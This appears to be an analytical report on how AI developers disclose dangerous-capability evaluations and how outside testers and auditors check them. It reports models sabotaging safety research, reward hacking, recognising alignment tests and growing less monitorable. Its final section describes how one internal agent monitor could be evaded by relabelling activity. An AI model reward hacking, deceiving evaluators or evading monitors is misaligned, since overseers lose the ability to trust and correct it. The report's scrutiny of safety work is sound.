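Medical standards apply most directly to human uplift studies, many of which are randomised trials. STREAM does not fully cover these studies, but McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run them and added preliminary advice. A developer should explain what it counted as a "novice", how much training in using AI the participants had, and how large an effect the study could detect. It should also describe how it kept the control group away from AI, since participants can use a chatbot at home and some search engines now include AI answers. In laboratory studies, one person who contaminates a shared workspace can also ruin other participants' samples. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, offers separate guidance for such trials and cites both CONSORT and STREAM.

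### Box-ticking, burden and adoption

Northway's second description shows how a company could score well with a bad argument. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent empty compliance by asking specific questions, such as what experience the question-writers had, instead of asking generally how the developer built the test. This makes vague answers harder to pass off as full ones, but it does not help with tests that a developer leaves out. Because graders score each reported test separately, a company could improve its record by omitting a test it had described badly. The only safeguard is that a developer must mention other important evidence to get full credit for the conclusion. Every criterion also carries the same weight, so a report could get a high total score while missing the one fact that mattered. ISED likewise warns that rigid reporting formats can encourage gaming.

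The points make the grading look more mechanical than it is. The wording of STREAM was clarified after five people tried out a late draft on two reports, but Reed and colleagues still could not avoid some subjective judgement when they applied the finished version. For most of the tests, two of them graded independently before all three met to settle differences, and in a few cases they had to vote.

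Reporting seems to add little work for developers that have already done the evaluation work. STREAM reports that many of its criteria can be met in a few sentences, and it supplies a three-page template in which a developer describes shared methods once. Northway's fuller description is only about 250 words long. Running a new expert baseline shortly before a launch would take far more work, but STREAM does not require one. A developer can earn full credit by explaining why a human comparison was infeasible or uninformative and offering another comparison. This keeps the standard practical, but it gives a well-explained lack of a human baseline the same credit as a completed study.

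Adoption is a more serious problem. No developer appears to have announced that it follows STREAM. Two of the standard's authors work at GovAI, a research organisation whose *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says its researchers "proposed" STREAM but names no company that has adopted it. Companies may have used parts of it without saying so. Some of their staff commented on the drafts, and Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

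STREAM also does not seem to have expanded beyond chemistry and biology. McCaslin and colleagues expected that extending it to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement would be relatively straightforward, but GovAI's page for the standard still has "ChemBio" in its title, and no second version seems to have appeared. Even within biology, the first version is not sufficient for red-teaming or uplift studies, which developers increasingly need as the benchmarks become too easy for models. It does not cover arguments about misalignment, like the one in Anthropic's August risk report.

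## What do developers' reports disclose and omit, and how do the companies compare?

Reed and colleagues, who all helped write STREAM, used it to score the 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out before the standard existed. For each chemical and biological benchmark in those reports, they counted how many of the applicable criteria the developer had met. The counts below include criteria that a developer met only in part, by giving the minimum.

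| Report | Test | Criteria met at least partly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Its best-described test | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Its best-described tests | 5 of 19 | 26% |

The reports had different gaps. On the Virology Capabilities Test, only Google gave labelled confidence intervals, but it omitted human scores, which OpenAI and Anthropic both gave. A report that matched the best of the three on each criterion would have met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, including eight fully. Each company could therefore have improved its report considerably by adopting its competitors' reporting practices.

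None of the reports met the other seven criteria. No developer included an example question, a full account of its elicitation, or the combination of results that would have changed its conclusion. The companies seem to have had some of this information. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" before testing but did not publish them, and Anthropic published a cut-off for many individual tests without explaining how it would combine the results.

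These scores cover three documents and one kind of test. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little about biology to score, so the scores probably make the industry of early 2025 look more open than it was. Reed and colleagues' impression is that reports have become more detailed over time, and they asked others to repeat the scoring for newer models.

### A fall in a broader index

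A much broader comparison, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), seems to show the opposite. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from training data and energy use to a model's economic effects. The average was 40.69 points, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

The fall in the average score since 2024 is hard to interpret because the indicators and the set of companies both changed. According to Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team made several indicators stricter so that vague disclosures would no longer count. It also scored DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14) for the first time. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

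Companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 74 percent of those the team contacted agreed to submit a report on their own practices, and these reports disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, only 30 percent agreed, and the team had to gather the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic. A company that stopped submitting reports could therefore lose points without withdrawing anything it had already published.

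But some companies became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its 2024 model but did not do so in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, to half its previous level, and Mistral's fell by 37.

The index covers safety tests only briefly. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually test their flagship models extensively but often disclose little about their methods and give too little detail for anyone to reproduce the results. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model worked out an answer or reproduced it from its training data.

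The overall ranking is a poor guide to who reports safety tests well. IBM came first with 95 points, largely because the index rewards openness about many other things, such as the data and computing power used to build a model. DeepSeek was in the same middle group as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, although it has published nothing for its V4 model comparable to their dangerous capability tests.

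### Nine companies in mid-2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains the most detailed recent comparison of safety reports. It covers nine companies and uses evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, summarised what each company had disclosed about its flagship model before asking a panel to grade the company. The table below condenses these summaries. Some of the outside testers' names come from the companies' survey answers, not their published reports.

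| Developer and model | Elicitation methods described | Comparison scores | Conclusion on the company's own scale | Outside testers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Extra reasoning, tools, number of attempts, helpful-only version | Human experts, other models | Unsure about the lower biological threshold, so safeguards apply; below the higher one | UK AI Security Institute |
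| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Tools, number of attempts, version with fewer refusals | Human experts, other models | High in biology and cybersecurity, below High in AI self-improvement | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, US and UK government institutes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Extra reasoning; tools and prompting covered in the report on Gemini 3 Pro | Earlier Gemini models; human solutions for research tasks | Below every threshold, but at the early-warning level in cybersecurity | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
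| Meta, Muse Spark | Tools, number of attempts, helpful-only version | Other models | High chemical and biological risk without safeguards, moderate or lower with them | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and others |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Version without safeguards | Human experts in biology, other models | None given | None |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None | None for safety tests | None given | None; the company said it commissioned no such tests |
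| DeepSeek V4, Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | None | None | None given | None |

An entry in the elicitation column means only that the company mentioned the method for at least some tests, which is a much lower standard than STREAM's. The table leaves out statistical uncertainty because the institute did not systematically compare the reports on it.

The largest difference is between the four companies at the top of the table and the rest. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reported tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and misalignment, and each explained its conclusions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the same version of the model that they used in the final round of safety tests. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after that round but described the changes.

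xAI's report is thinner. It covers biology, chemistry, cybersecurity, deception and manipulation, but not AI research. xAI did disclose an unflattering result, that Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor. However, it set no formal threshold for deception, so readers can't tell how bad a score would have had to be for the company to do anything about it.

Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws in real software. This was the one number Z.ai published that could have been part of a safety assessment. Anthropic ran the same benchmark on Opus 4.7 as part of its cyber risk assessment, but Z.ai presented its score as a measure of capability and did not address what an attacker could do with the model.

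The four leading companies also differ in how many attempts they count. Meta reported Muse Spark's results on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, for anywhere from one to 30 attempts. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 solved 96 percent of a selection of Cybench challenges in a single attempt. Readers can compare that with Meta's single-attempt score, provided that both companies used the same challenges. OpenAI counted the best of 12 attempts on its own hacking challenges, so its scores are not comparable with either company's.

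OpenAI was unusually specific about some of its human baselines. For TroubleshootingBench, which has three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols, it reported that 12 people with PhDs took the test and that an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4 percent. It also disclosed that one test of AI research skills has 20 problems, each of which had delayed its senior staff by at least a day. With so few problems, a score of 50 percent would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

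### What even the leading reports left out

None of the nine companies reported a human uplift trial for its flagship model in the table. Anthropic had run such trials for Opus 4.6 but relied on red-teaming and automated tests for Opus 4.7. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of a randomised uplift trial from OpenAI since the GPT-5 system card. The closest equivalent for Google was a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories in which novices used models including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

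The reports contain a great deal of evidence about what models can do in text and on a computer, but very little about what people can do with them in a laboratory. Companies now release models every few months, so it would be unreasonable to expect a new laboratory trial for each one. However, assuming the safeguards are the same, a result for an older model gives only a lower limit on how much a better one might help.

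Coverage of manipulation was also uneven. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.7 could run campaigns to suppress voting or to polarise a country, and concluded that people would still have to direct most of the work. Google measured how far conversations with its model changed people's beliefs. In the condition with the largest effect, the odds of a change in belief were 3.6 times as high with Gemini 3.1 Pro as without AI, the same maximum as for Gemini 3 Pro. Google put this below its alert threshold. OpenAI reported no manipulation tests for GPT-5.5. The institute lists none for Meta either, although Meta tested Muse Spark's ability to deceive people as part of a cyberattack.

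These omissions partly reflect what each company has promised to test, so a report can describe every test thoroughly and still omit a risk that the company decided not to measure. Google's safety framework includes manipulation, for example, while Anthropic tested it even though the results had no bearing on any threshold in its own framework. One of the institute's reviewers complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and do not discuss how they choose them.

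### Late, partial and missing reports

The best-documented delay is Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In April 2025, the company was still calling the model's card "forthcoming". A preview card was out by May 9, and the longer report that Reed and colleagues scored is dated June 27, about three months after the March version of the model. Despite the extra time, it was the least complete of the three reports they scored.

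Sometimes a card covers only part of a release. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. This can leave readers unsure about the risks of the most capable version, because a model that gets more time or computing power for each answer may also do better on dangerous tasks.

Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives brief conclusions and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail about the evaluations. This is reasonable if the methods stayed the same, but readers have to work out for themselves which parts of the older report still apply. The institute's reviewers ranked Google slightly behind Anthropic and OpenAI because its model cards were less detailed. Google has since published a full safety report on Gemini 4 Argon.

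The institute found no dangerous capability evaluations for DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3, and none of the three companies answered its survey. It suggests that Chinese companies may publish fewer voluntary commitments partly because they deal with regulators in other ways, and it notes that no binding national rule in China explicitly covers the risks of frontier models. That explanation doesn't apply to Mistral, which is French. Some of these companies may also run tests without publishing them. The institute, like anyone who relies on public documents, can't distinguish a company that has poor practices from one that is merely secretive.

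Anthropic and OpenAI now usually publish their reports on time. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol. Outside testers' own accounts can take longer. SecureBio delivered its final report to OpenAI on November 13, but its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) came out on December 2, so someone deciding on launch day whether to trust the model would have had only OpenAI's account.

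### The Future of Life Institute's grades

Seven specialists in AI and its governance graded the companies for the Summer 2026 index. They scored each company in up to six areas, and the institute averaged their scores. The table shows the overall score, where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C, and the grades in the two areas most closely related to safety reports.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
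|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- |

The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic an overall grade of C+ and Google DeepMind a C. It lists OpenAI's grade as a C in its table but a C+ in its text, which is a reason to compare the scores instead.

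Risk assessment is the most relevant column. Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks, and one praised Anthropic's tests of autonomous research, scheming and misalignment. Meta got credit for running more internal and external tests than before. One reviewer said xAI's assessment had "gaping holes". The leading companies lost marks because they had run no uplift trials and had almost no independent review of their evaluations.

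Even this column measures more than reporting. On the grading scale, a C means that a company's assessments are partial, its elicitation or validity is uneven, it has little external input, and serious harms are "mostly controlled". A company that described weak tests in perfect detail would therefore deserve a low grade. Reviewers could also weigh the six indicators as they liked, so two reviewers might give the same company a C+ for different reasons.

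Most of the information-sharing grade concerns things other than system cards. Its ten indicators include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, whether it has signed various voluntary codes, whether it answered the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed a statement in favour of prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Reviewers also criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind for their stance towards AI regulation. These may be good reasons to trust a company less, but they are judgements about policy, and a reader who disagrees with the institute on policy has reason to discount them.

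The overall score reflects reporting even less, since it includes military contracts, whistleblower protection and harm to users. As a result, Z.ai and Alibaba rank above xAI overall, although xAI did better than either on risk assessment. It published some dangerous capability tests, and they published none. xAI's failing grades came from other areas, including current harms, where reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of minors.

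### Do the results support the conclusions?

In his 2025 post on evaluation reports, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, argued that besides the problems with elicitation, the reports mostly did not support the companies' claims about safety. He said developers published scores that often looked high, then concluded that the model was not too dangerous without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. A company could describe its tests fully and still be open to this objection.

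Google based its decision on Gemini 2.5 Pro mainly on specialists' judgements of longer answers, and less on the multiple-choice scores that readers could see.

Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may have good reasons not to decide by formula while the science is at an early stage. This is a fair argument for using judgement, but it doesn't justify leaving that judgement unexplained.

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were no longer using test scores to argue that a model lacked the lower level of capability, at least for biological weapons. Anthropic could not tell with confidence whether Opus 4.7 had reached its lower threshold, so it applied the safeguards. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having High capability, and Meta stated that it could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to a catastrophe if released without safeguards. Stein-Perlman's objection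 therefore has less force against these three companies, though it still applies to Google, which concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave accurate and actionable information but not sufficiently complete instructions for the critical stages.

When a company treats a model as dangerous, its case for safety depends on the safeguards working, however cautious it was about the threshold. In late October 2026, SecureBio received an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its separate biological filters switched off, and found that the model itself rarely refused requests to design sequences that evade DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the complete system would have missed this weakness.

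Companies still have to argue that a model falls below the higher thresholds, and the quality of their arguments varies. OpenAI explained fairly clearly that it rated GPT-5.5 below Critical in cybersecurity because the model could not, on its own, produce a complete working attack on well-protected real systems. A later model might be able to do so, and OpenAI did rate GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September.

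Anthropic's argument about AI research was harder to check. The company concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold for automating research partly because the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. The official in charge of Anthropic's safety framework made that judgement, drawing on conversations with staff and observations of their work. Anthropic also tracked how quickly its models were improving and found no sustained doubling of the pace. It published scores on several research tasks but did not use them to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

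This is sensible, because once a model does well on every short research task, more of the same tasks reveal little about whether it can replace a scientist, and the people who work with it every day may know more. However, outsiders can't observe that work. They can compare a benchmark score with earlier models' scores or another company's results, but they have no similar way to check an official's impression of how the staff are getting on, which was the evidence that decided the question.

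OpenAI has since made it easier to see which tests affect its decisions. The GPT-6.2 card lists tests under the threshold they help to assess, such as High or Critical biological capability, and puts the rest under "additional informational assessments".

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated Astra as High for AI self-improvement and Sol, the other model in the card, below that level, but gave both the same ratings in biology and cybersecurity. Where OpenAI gives scores for both models on the same test, readers can get some idea of what separates a High rating from a lower one. They had less evidence of this with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had judged to have no plausible chance of reaching High.

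### Where developers put bad news

A report can disclose a result and still make it easy to miss, which is one of the main criticisms in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models.

The card includes a finding by the British government's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against attempts to study its own behaviour. Mythos 5 was also worse at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and at handling conversations about self-harm. Simula argues that Anthropic reported these results quietly beneath a reassuring headline. It found comparable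 declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considers this an industry-wide problem.

The summary of Simula's analysis does not give the rates behind "seven times as likely", which could describe a rise from 0.1 percent to 0.7 percent or from 10 percent to 70 percent, so the result could be compatible with a reassuring conclusion. Even so, a company that reports a decline deep in a long card and leaves it out of the headline is relying on readers to find it, and most won't read that far.

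Simula also found that several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results depended on internal test frameworks, very large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use, so outsiders could not reproduce them. OpenAI and Google had the same problem. Anthropic disclosed more than they did about how its model compared with competitors' and about contamination, which happens when test questions get into the training data, but it had stopped disclosing some contamination details it used to provide.

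The same card mentions a safeguard that reduces the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly notifying the user. A customer or outside researcher who gets a poor answer therefore can't easily tell whether the safeguard or a lack of ability caused it.

In September, OpenAI prominently reported a decline in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra. A numbered list of main points in the model's card stated plainly that monitorability had decreased since GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it had become harder to detect misbehaviour by watching how the model reasons and acts. In the same list, OpenAI pointed readers to an explanation of how its alignment tests might be misleading because the model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. OpenAI also said that it was monitoring Astra for misalignment whenever the model used tools, which required considerable computing power.

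## Who outside the company tests its models or reviews its reports, and on what terms?

Outsiders can check a developer's safety claims in two ways. They can run their own tests on the model (external testing) or judge the developer's evidence and reasoning (external review). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, makes much the same distinction in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), where it calls independent testing "robustness" and review "confirmation". It also describes a third role, "supplementation", in which specialists help a developer build its own tests, as the virologists who wrote Northway's questions did.

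The Forum points out that someone who reviews only the design of a test can't catch errors that appear when the test is run. A tester with access only to the model can discover a dangerous ability but can't tell whether the company broke its own release rule.

### Testing is much more common than review

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports on particular models from March 2023 to September 2026. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three concern Chinese models, which METR tested without the developers' involvement.

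Outside reviews of a company's risk assessment are newer and rarer than outside tests of its models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed outside assessment as of December 2025 in *Frontier AI Auditing* and gave two early examples of such reviews: METR's review of Anthropic's pilot risk report and an outside review of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss. METR published further reviews of Anthropic's documents in March and May 2026. In September, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most outside evaluators still only test versions of a model through an API, the interface that lets software send requests to it.

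Anyone can download gpt-oss and retrain it. A malicious user could try to make it more dangerous, so OpenAI's risk assessment paid particular attention to what such training could achieve. OpenAI invited outside groups to review its method by showing them earlier drafts of the assessment, and they replied with criticisms and recommendations.

Brundage and colleagues also mention that OpenAI and Anthropic assessed the safety of each other's models in 2025. A rival has engineers as skilled as the developer's and doesn't rely on income from the company whose models it tests. However, it has a commercial interest in the result, and it may be lenient with a company that will test its models in return.

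### The main evaluators

METR focuses on what models can do without supervision, including AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model hides what it is trying to do. SecureBio specialises in biology and Irregular in cybersecurity. Gray Swan and FAR.AI try to get around safeguards. The main government bodies are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test for cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and attack the models' safeguards. The UK institute also tests for misalignment.

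External evaluators are not always independent of the developer. The Future of Life Institute recorded nine outside testers for OpenAI's GPT-5, including the red team of Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives good examples of what outsiders can add. In one, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

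Apollo told GPT-5.5, in effect, that a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 percent of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in a control condition. Apollo would have missed this if it had seen only the answers.

The UK AI Security Institute considers the science too immature for independent evaluations to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

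### The terms that decide what a result is worth

What an evaluator can test depends on how much access it has to the model. With "black-box" access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers. "Gray-box" access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as the reasoning it writes before answering (its chain of thought). "White-box" access includes the model's weights and all its internal activity. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators at the end of 2025 had only black-box access, often the same as any customer's. Separately, an evaluator needs access to a version without safeguards to measure the model itself rather than the product.

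Evaluators accept restrictions in return for access. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes giving each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and letting only the researchers evaluating the model see what it writes.

Outside evaluators also have little time. Brundage and colleagues found that they rarely had more than a few weeks and sometimes had only days. They also faced strict limits on the number of requests, software faults that appeared only after hours of testing, and developers who updated the model halfway through. The UK AI Security Institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 22, 2025, a week before Anthropic released the model.

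An evaluator with a small computing budget may also underestimate what a model can do. In one of the British institute's cyber tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

It also matters who chooses and pays the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who get most of their income from a few large clients. METR avoids this problem because it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. However, it accepts free access and tokens from developers, and it could not test an unreleased model without their consent.

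Finally, if the developer controls publication, readers of a favourable report can't tell whether less favourable ones remain private.

The Future of Life Institute compared these terms across eight companies in November 2025. Much of its information came from the companies' answers to a survey.

| Developer and model | Evaluators named | Deepest access | Longest period | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
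| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Pre-release versions | Not given | After company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio | Helpful-only or base model | 2 to 3 weeks | With OpenAI's approval for pre-release tests; freely for tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Safety filters off | 3 to 5 weeks | Google wrote the reports itself |
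| xAI, Grok 4 | None | Helpful-only or base model | More than 5 weeks | After company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Helpful-only or base model | Not given | Freely after release |
| Meta, Llama 4; DeepSeek, R1; Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None | Not given | Not given | Not given |

xAI gave its evaluators the longest access in the table, but since it did not name them, nobody can ask them what they found. Z.ai reported the most generous publication terms, and said its outside tests took place before the model was in wide use inside the company. Yet Brundage and colleagues, writing two months later, knew of no outside testing of a Chinese system before its release. The academy that tested Z.ai's model also belongs to a Chinese government ministry.

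The table has little information about payment, which the institute recorded only for Google. The outsiders Google paid gave their data and analyses to its staff to rate and write up. The outsiders chose their own methods but did not control the conclusions Google published.

OpenAI let outside evaluators check the facts in its system card's account of their tests, but it had the final say over the content. The tests ended only after GPT-5 was in broad use inside the company, so they could inform the public release but not the decision to use the model internally.

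### What changed in 2026

The institute's later comparison showed that by June 2026 Google and Meta had also named outside testers, while xAI and Z.ai had named none. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has also let METR and Apollo read its models' reasoning traces, not just their answers, where they need them. It now also advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models.

METR obtained much better publication terms from four companies in early 2026. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also answered a detailed questionnaire about their models' capabilities and how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote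 a public report on all four, and none of them had the right to approve it. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies still had a good deal of control. Any of them could have silently left the exercise before approving the release of its information. They could also remove or anonymise non-public facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions.

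METR acknowledges that its wish to keep good relations with the companies affected the design of the exercise and some of its judgements. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, so the report doesn't show which of them manages its internal models best. METR stands by its conclusions, and I see no reason to doubt them. But since METR takes no payment, its experience suggests that ending payments from developers would not be enough to make evaluators fully independent.

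Evaluators' resources have not kept up with their task. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator said that testing whether a model can exploit unpublished software flaws would require him to buy information about them. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Some evaluators therefore want to test models during training instead of just before release.

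### What companies and critics consider good practice

The developers' guidance is mostly about technique. The Frontier Model Forum wants outside assessors to have relevant expertise, rigorous methods, good security and independent judgement. It sees their work as a complement to internal testing and leaves developers to decide when and how deeply to involve them. A model far from any danger threshold might need only a targeted check, while a model near one might justify both review and independent testing. The Forum also recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need. This is sensible for security, but it only works if the developer can tell in advance what the assessors will need.

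OpenAI asks evaluators to specify which of three kinds of claim they are testing: that a model has a capability, that its safeguards withstand attack, or that one model outperforms another. It also asks them to report details that STREAM requires, such as the exact system and the elicitation, and to explain how they checked for distortions such as reward hacking, refusals, faulty tasks and leaked answers. Most of this would help readers a great deal, but the list doesn't include who chose and paid the evaluator or who approved the text. Staufer and colleagues wanted both in an audit card.

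OpenAI has also begun to set out what it wants from these outsiders. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the company had named four areas for them to work on and seven principles to follow. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable when attackers could use the findings, but less so when the finding is that a company broke a promise.

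Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the main problem is that developers largely decide what evaluators test, who does the work, who pays, what becomes public and how to interpret it. A developer that agrees to an evaluation voluntarily can decline the next one, and an evaluator that the developer commissions and pays has a conflict of interest. Anthropic, for example, has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice.

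Kalkar and colleagues also worry about who becomes an evaluator. The pool is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' staff, and many of its members share the same social circles and views about which risks matter. Evaluators may therefore overlook the same problems as the developers, even if nobody pressures them.

They propose a system of licensed verification organisations instead. Before testing, an evaluator would write a plan that included a request for the information it needed, and a separate oversight body would decide whether the request was proportionate. If the company objected, it could propose an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The company and the oversight body would receive the full findings, while the public would get a structured statement of the scope, result and limitations.

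Evaluators could also return a verdict of "insufficient evidence", so that a company could not improve its result by withholding information. I think this is the most useful of the proposals in the short term, because evaluators could adopt it without a new law. The other proposals depend on institutions that mostly don't exist yet. Several US states have started to pass laws on verification organisations or audits, but Kalkar and colleagues think these laws focus too much on catastrophic risks and too little on the everyday use of AI.

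### Four levels of assurance

Outside checks vary widely, so readers need to know how much confidence each one justifies. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose, with rough estimates of their costs.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the audit can detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API; some internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
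| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions; staff in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; any system, process or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
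| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; computer hardware; facilities, sometimes without notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose Northway had run its virology test with five different prompts and reported only the lowest score. An AAL-1 auditor, who largely takes the company's statements at face value, would probably miss this. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the tests and check the logs, and might well find the other four scores.

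Suppose Northway was also training a much stronger model in secret. The AAL-2 auditor would be unlikely to find it, because auditors at this level assume that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. An AAL-3 auditor could compare the company's total use of computing power with its declared training runs and notice that the runs did not account for all of it. If Northway had falsified those records as well, exposing the fraud would require an AAL-4 audit, which includes checks on the hardware itself.

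Audits at the higher levels also cover more of the company, which protects readers from what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws a conclusion about a whole company from one part of it. For example, an audit of Anthropic's public models in mid-2026 could have been accurate and still missed the more capable Model 2. A correct result can also become outdated if the developer relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool, so the auditors would need to monitor changes and withdraw conclusions that no longer hold.

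In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's four-company exercise had some of the breadth of AAL-2 but lasted about as long as an AAL-1 audit.

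Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo, so they have an interest in its adoption. This is a reason to be cautious about the recommendations, but less so about the scale, which readers can use to ask what a particular audit could have detected, even if no company ever pays for the higher levels.

### Evaluators inside the company

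Charnock and colleagues propose a more immediate change, the embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work within the company, usually in its offices, with access similar to that of employees doing the same kind of work. This lets them examine the systems the company uses to control its internal models, which they couldn't do through an API.

METR carried out the first one at Anthropic in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). One monitor covered only activity that other software had labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single setting could give an agent's activity a different label, so that the monitor missed it. METR considered this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

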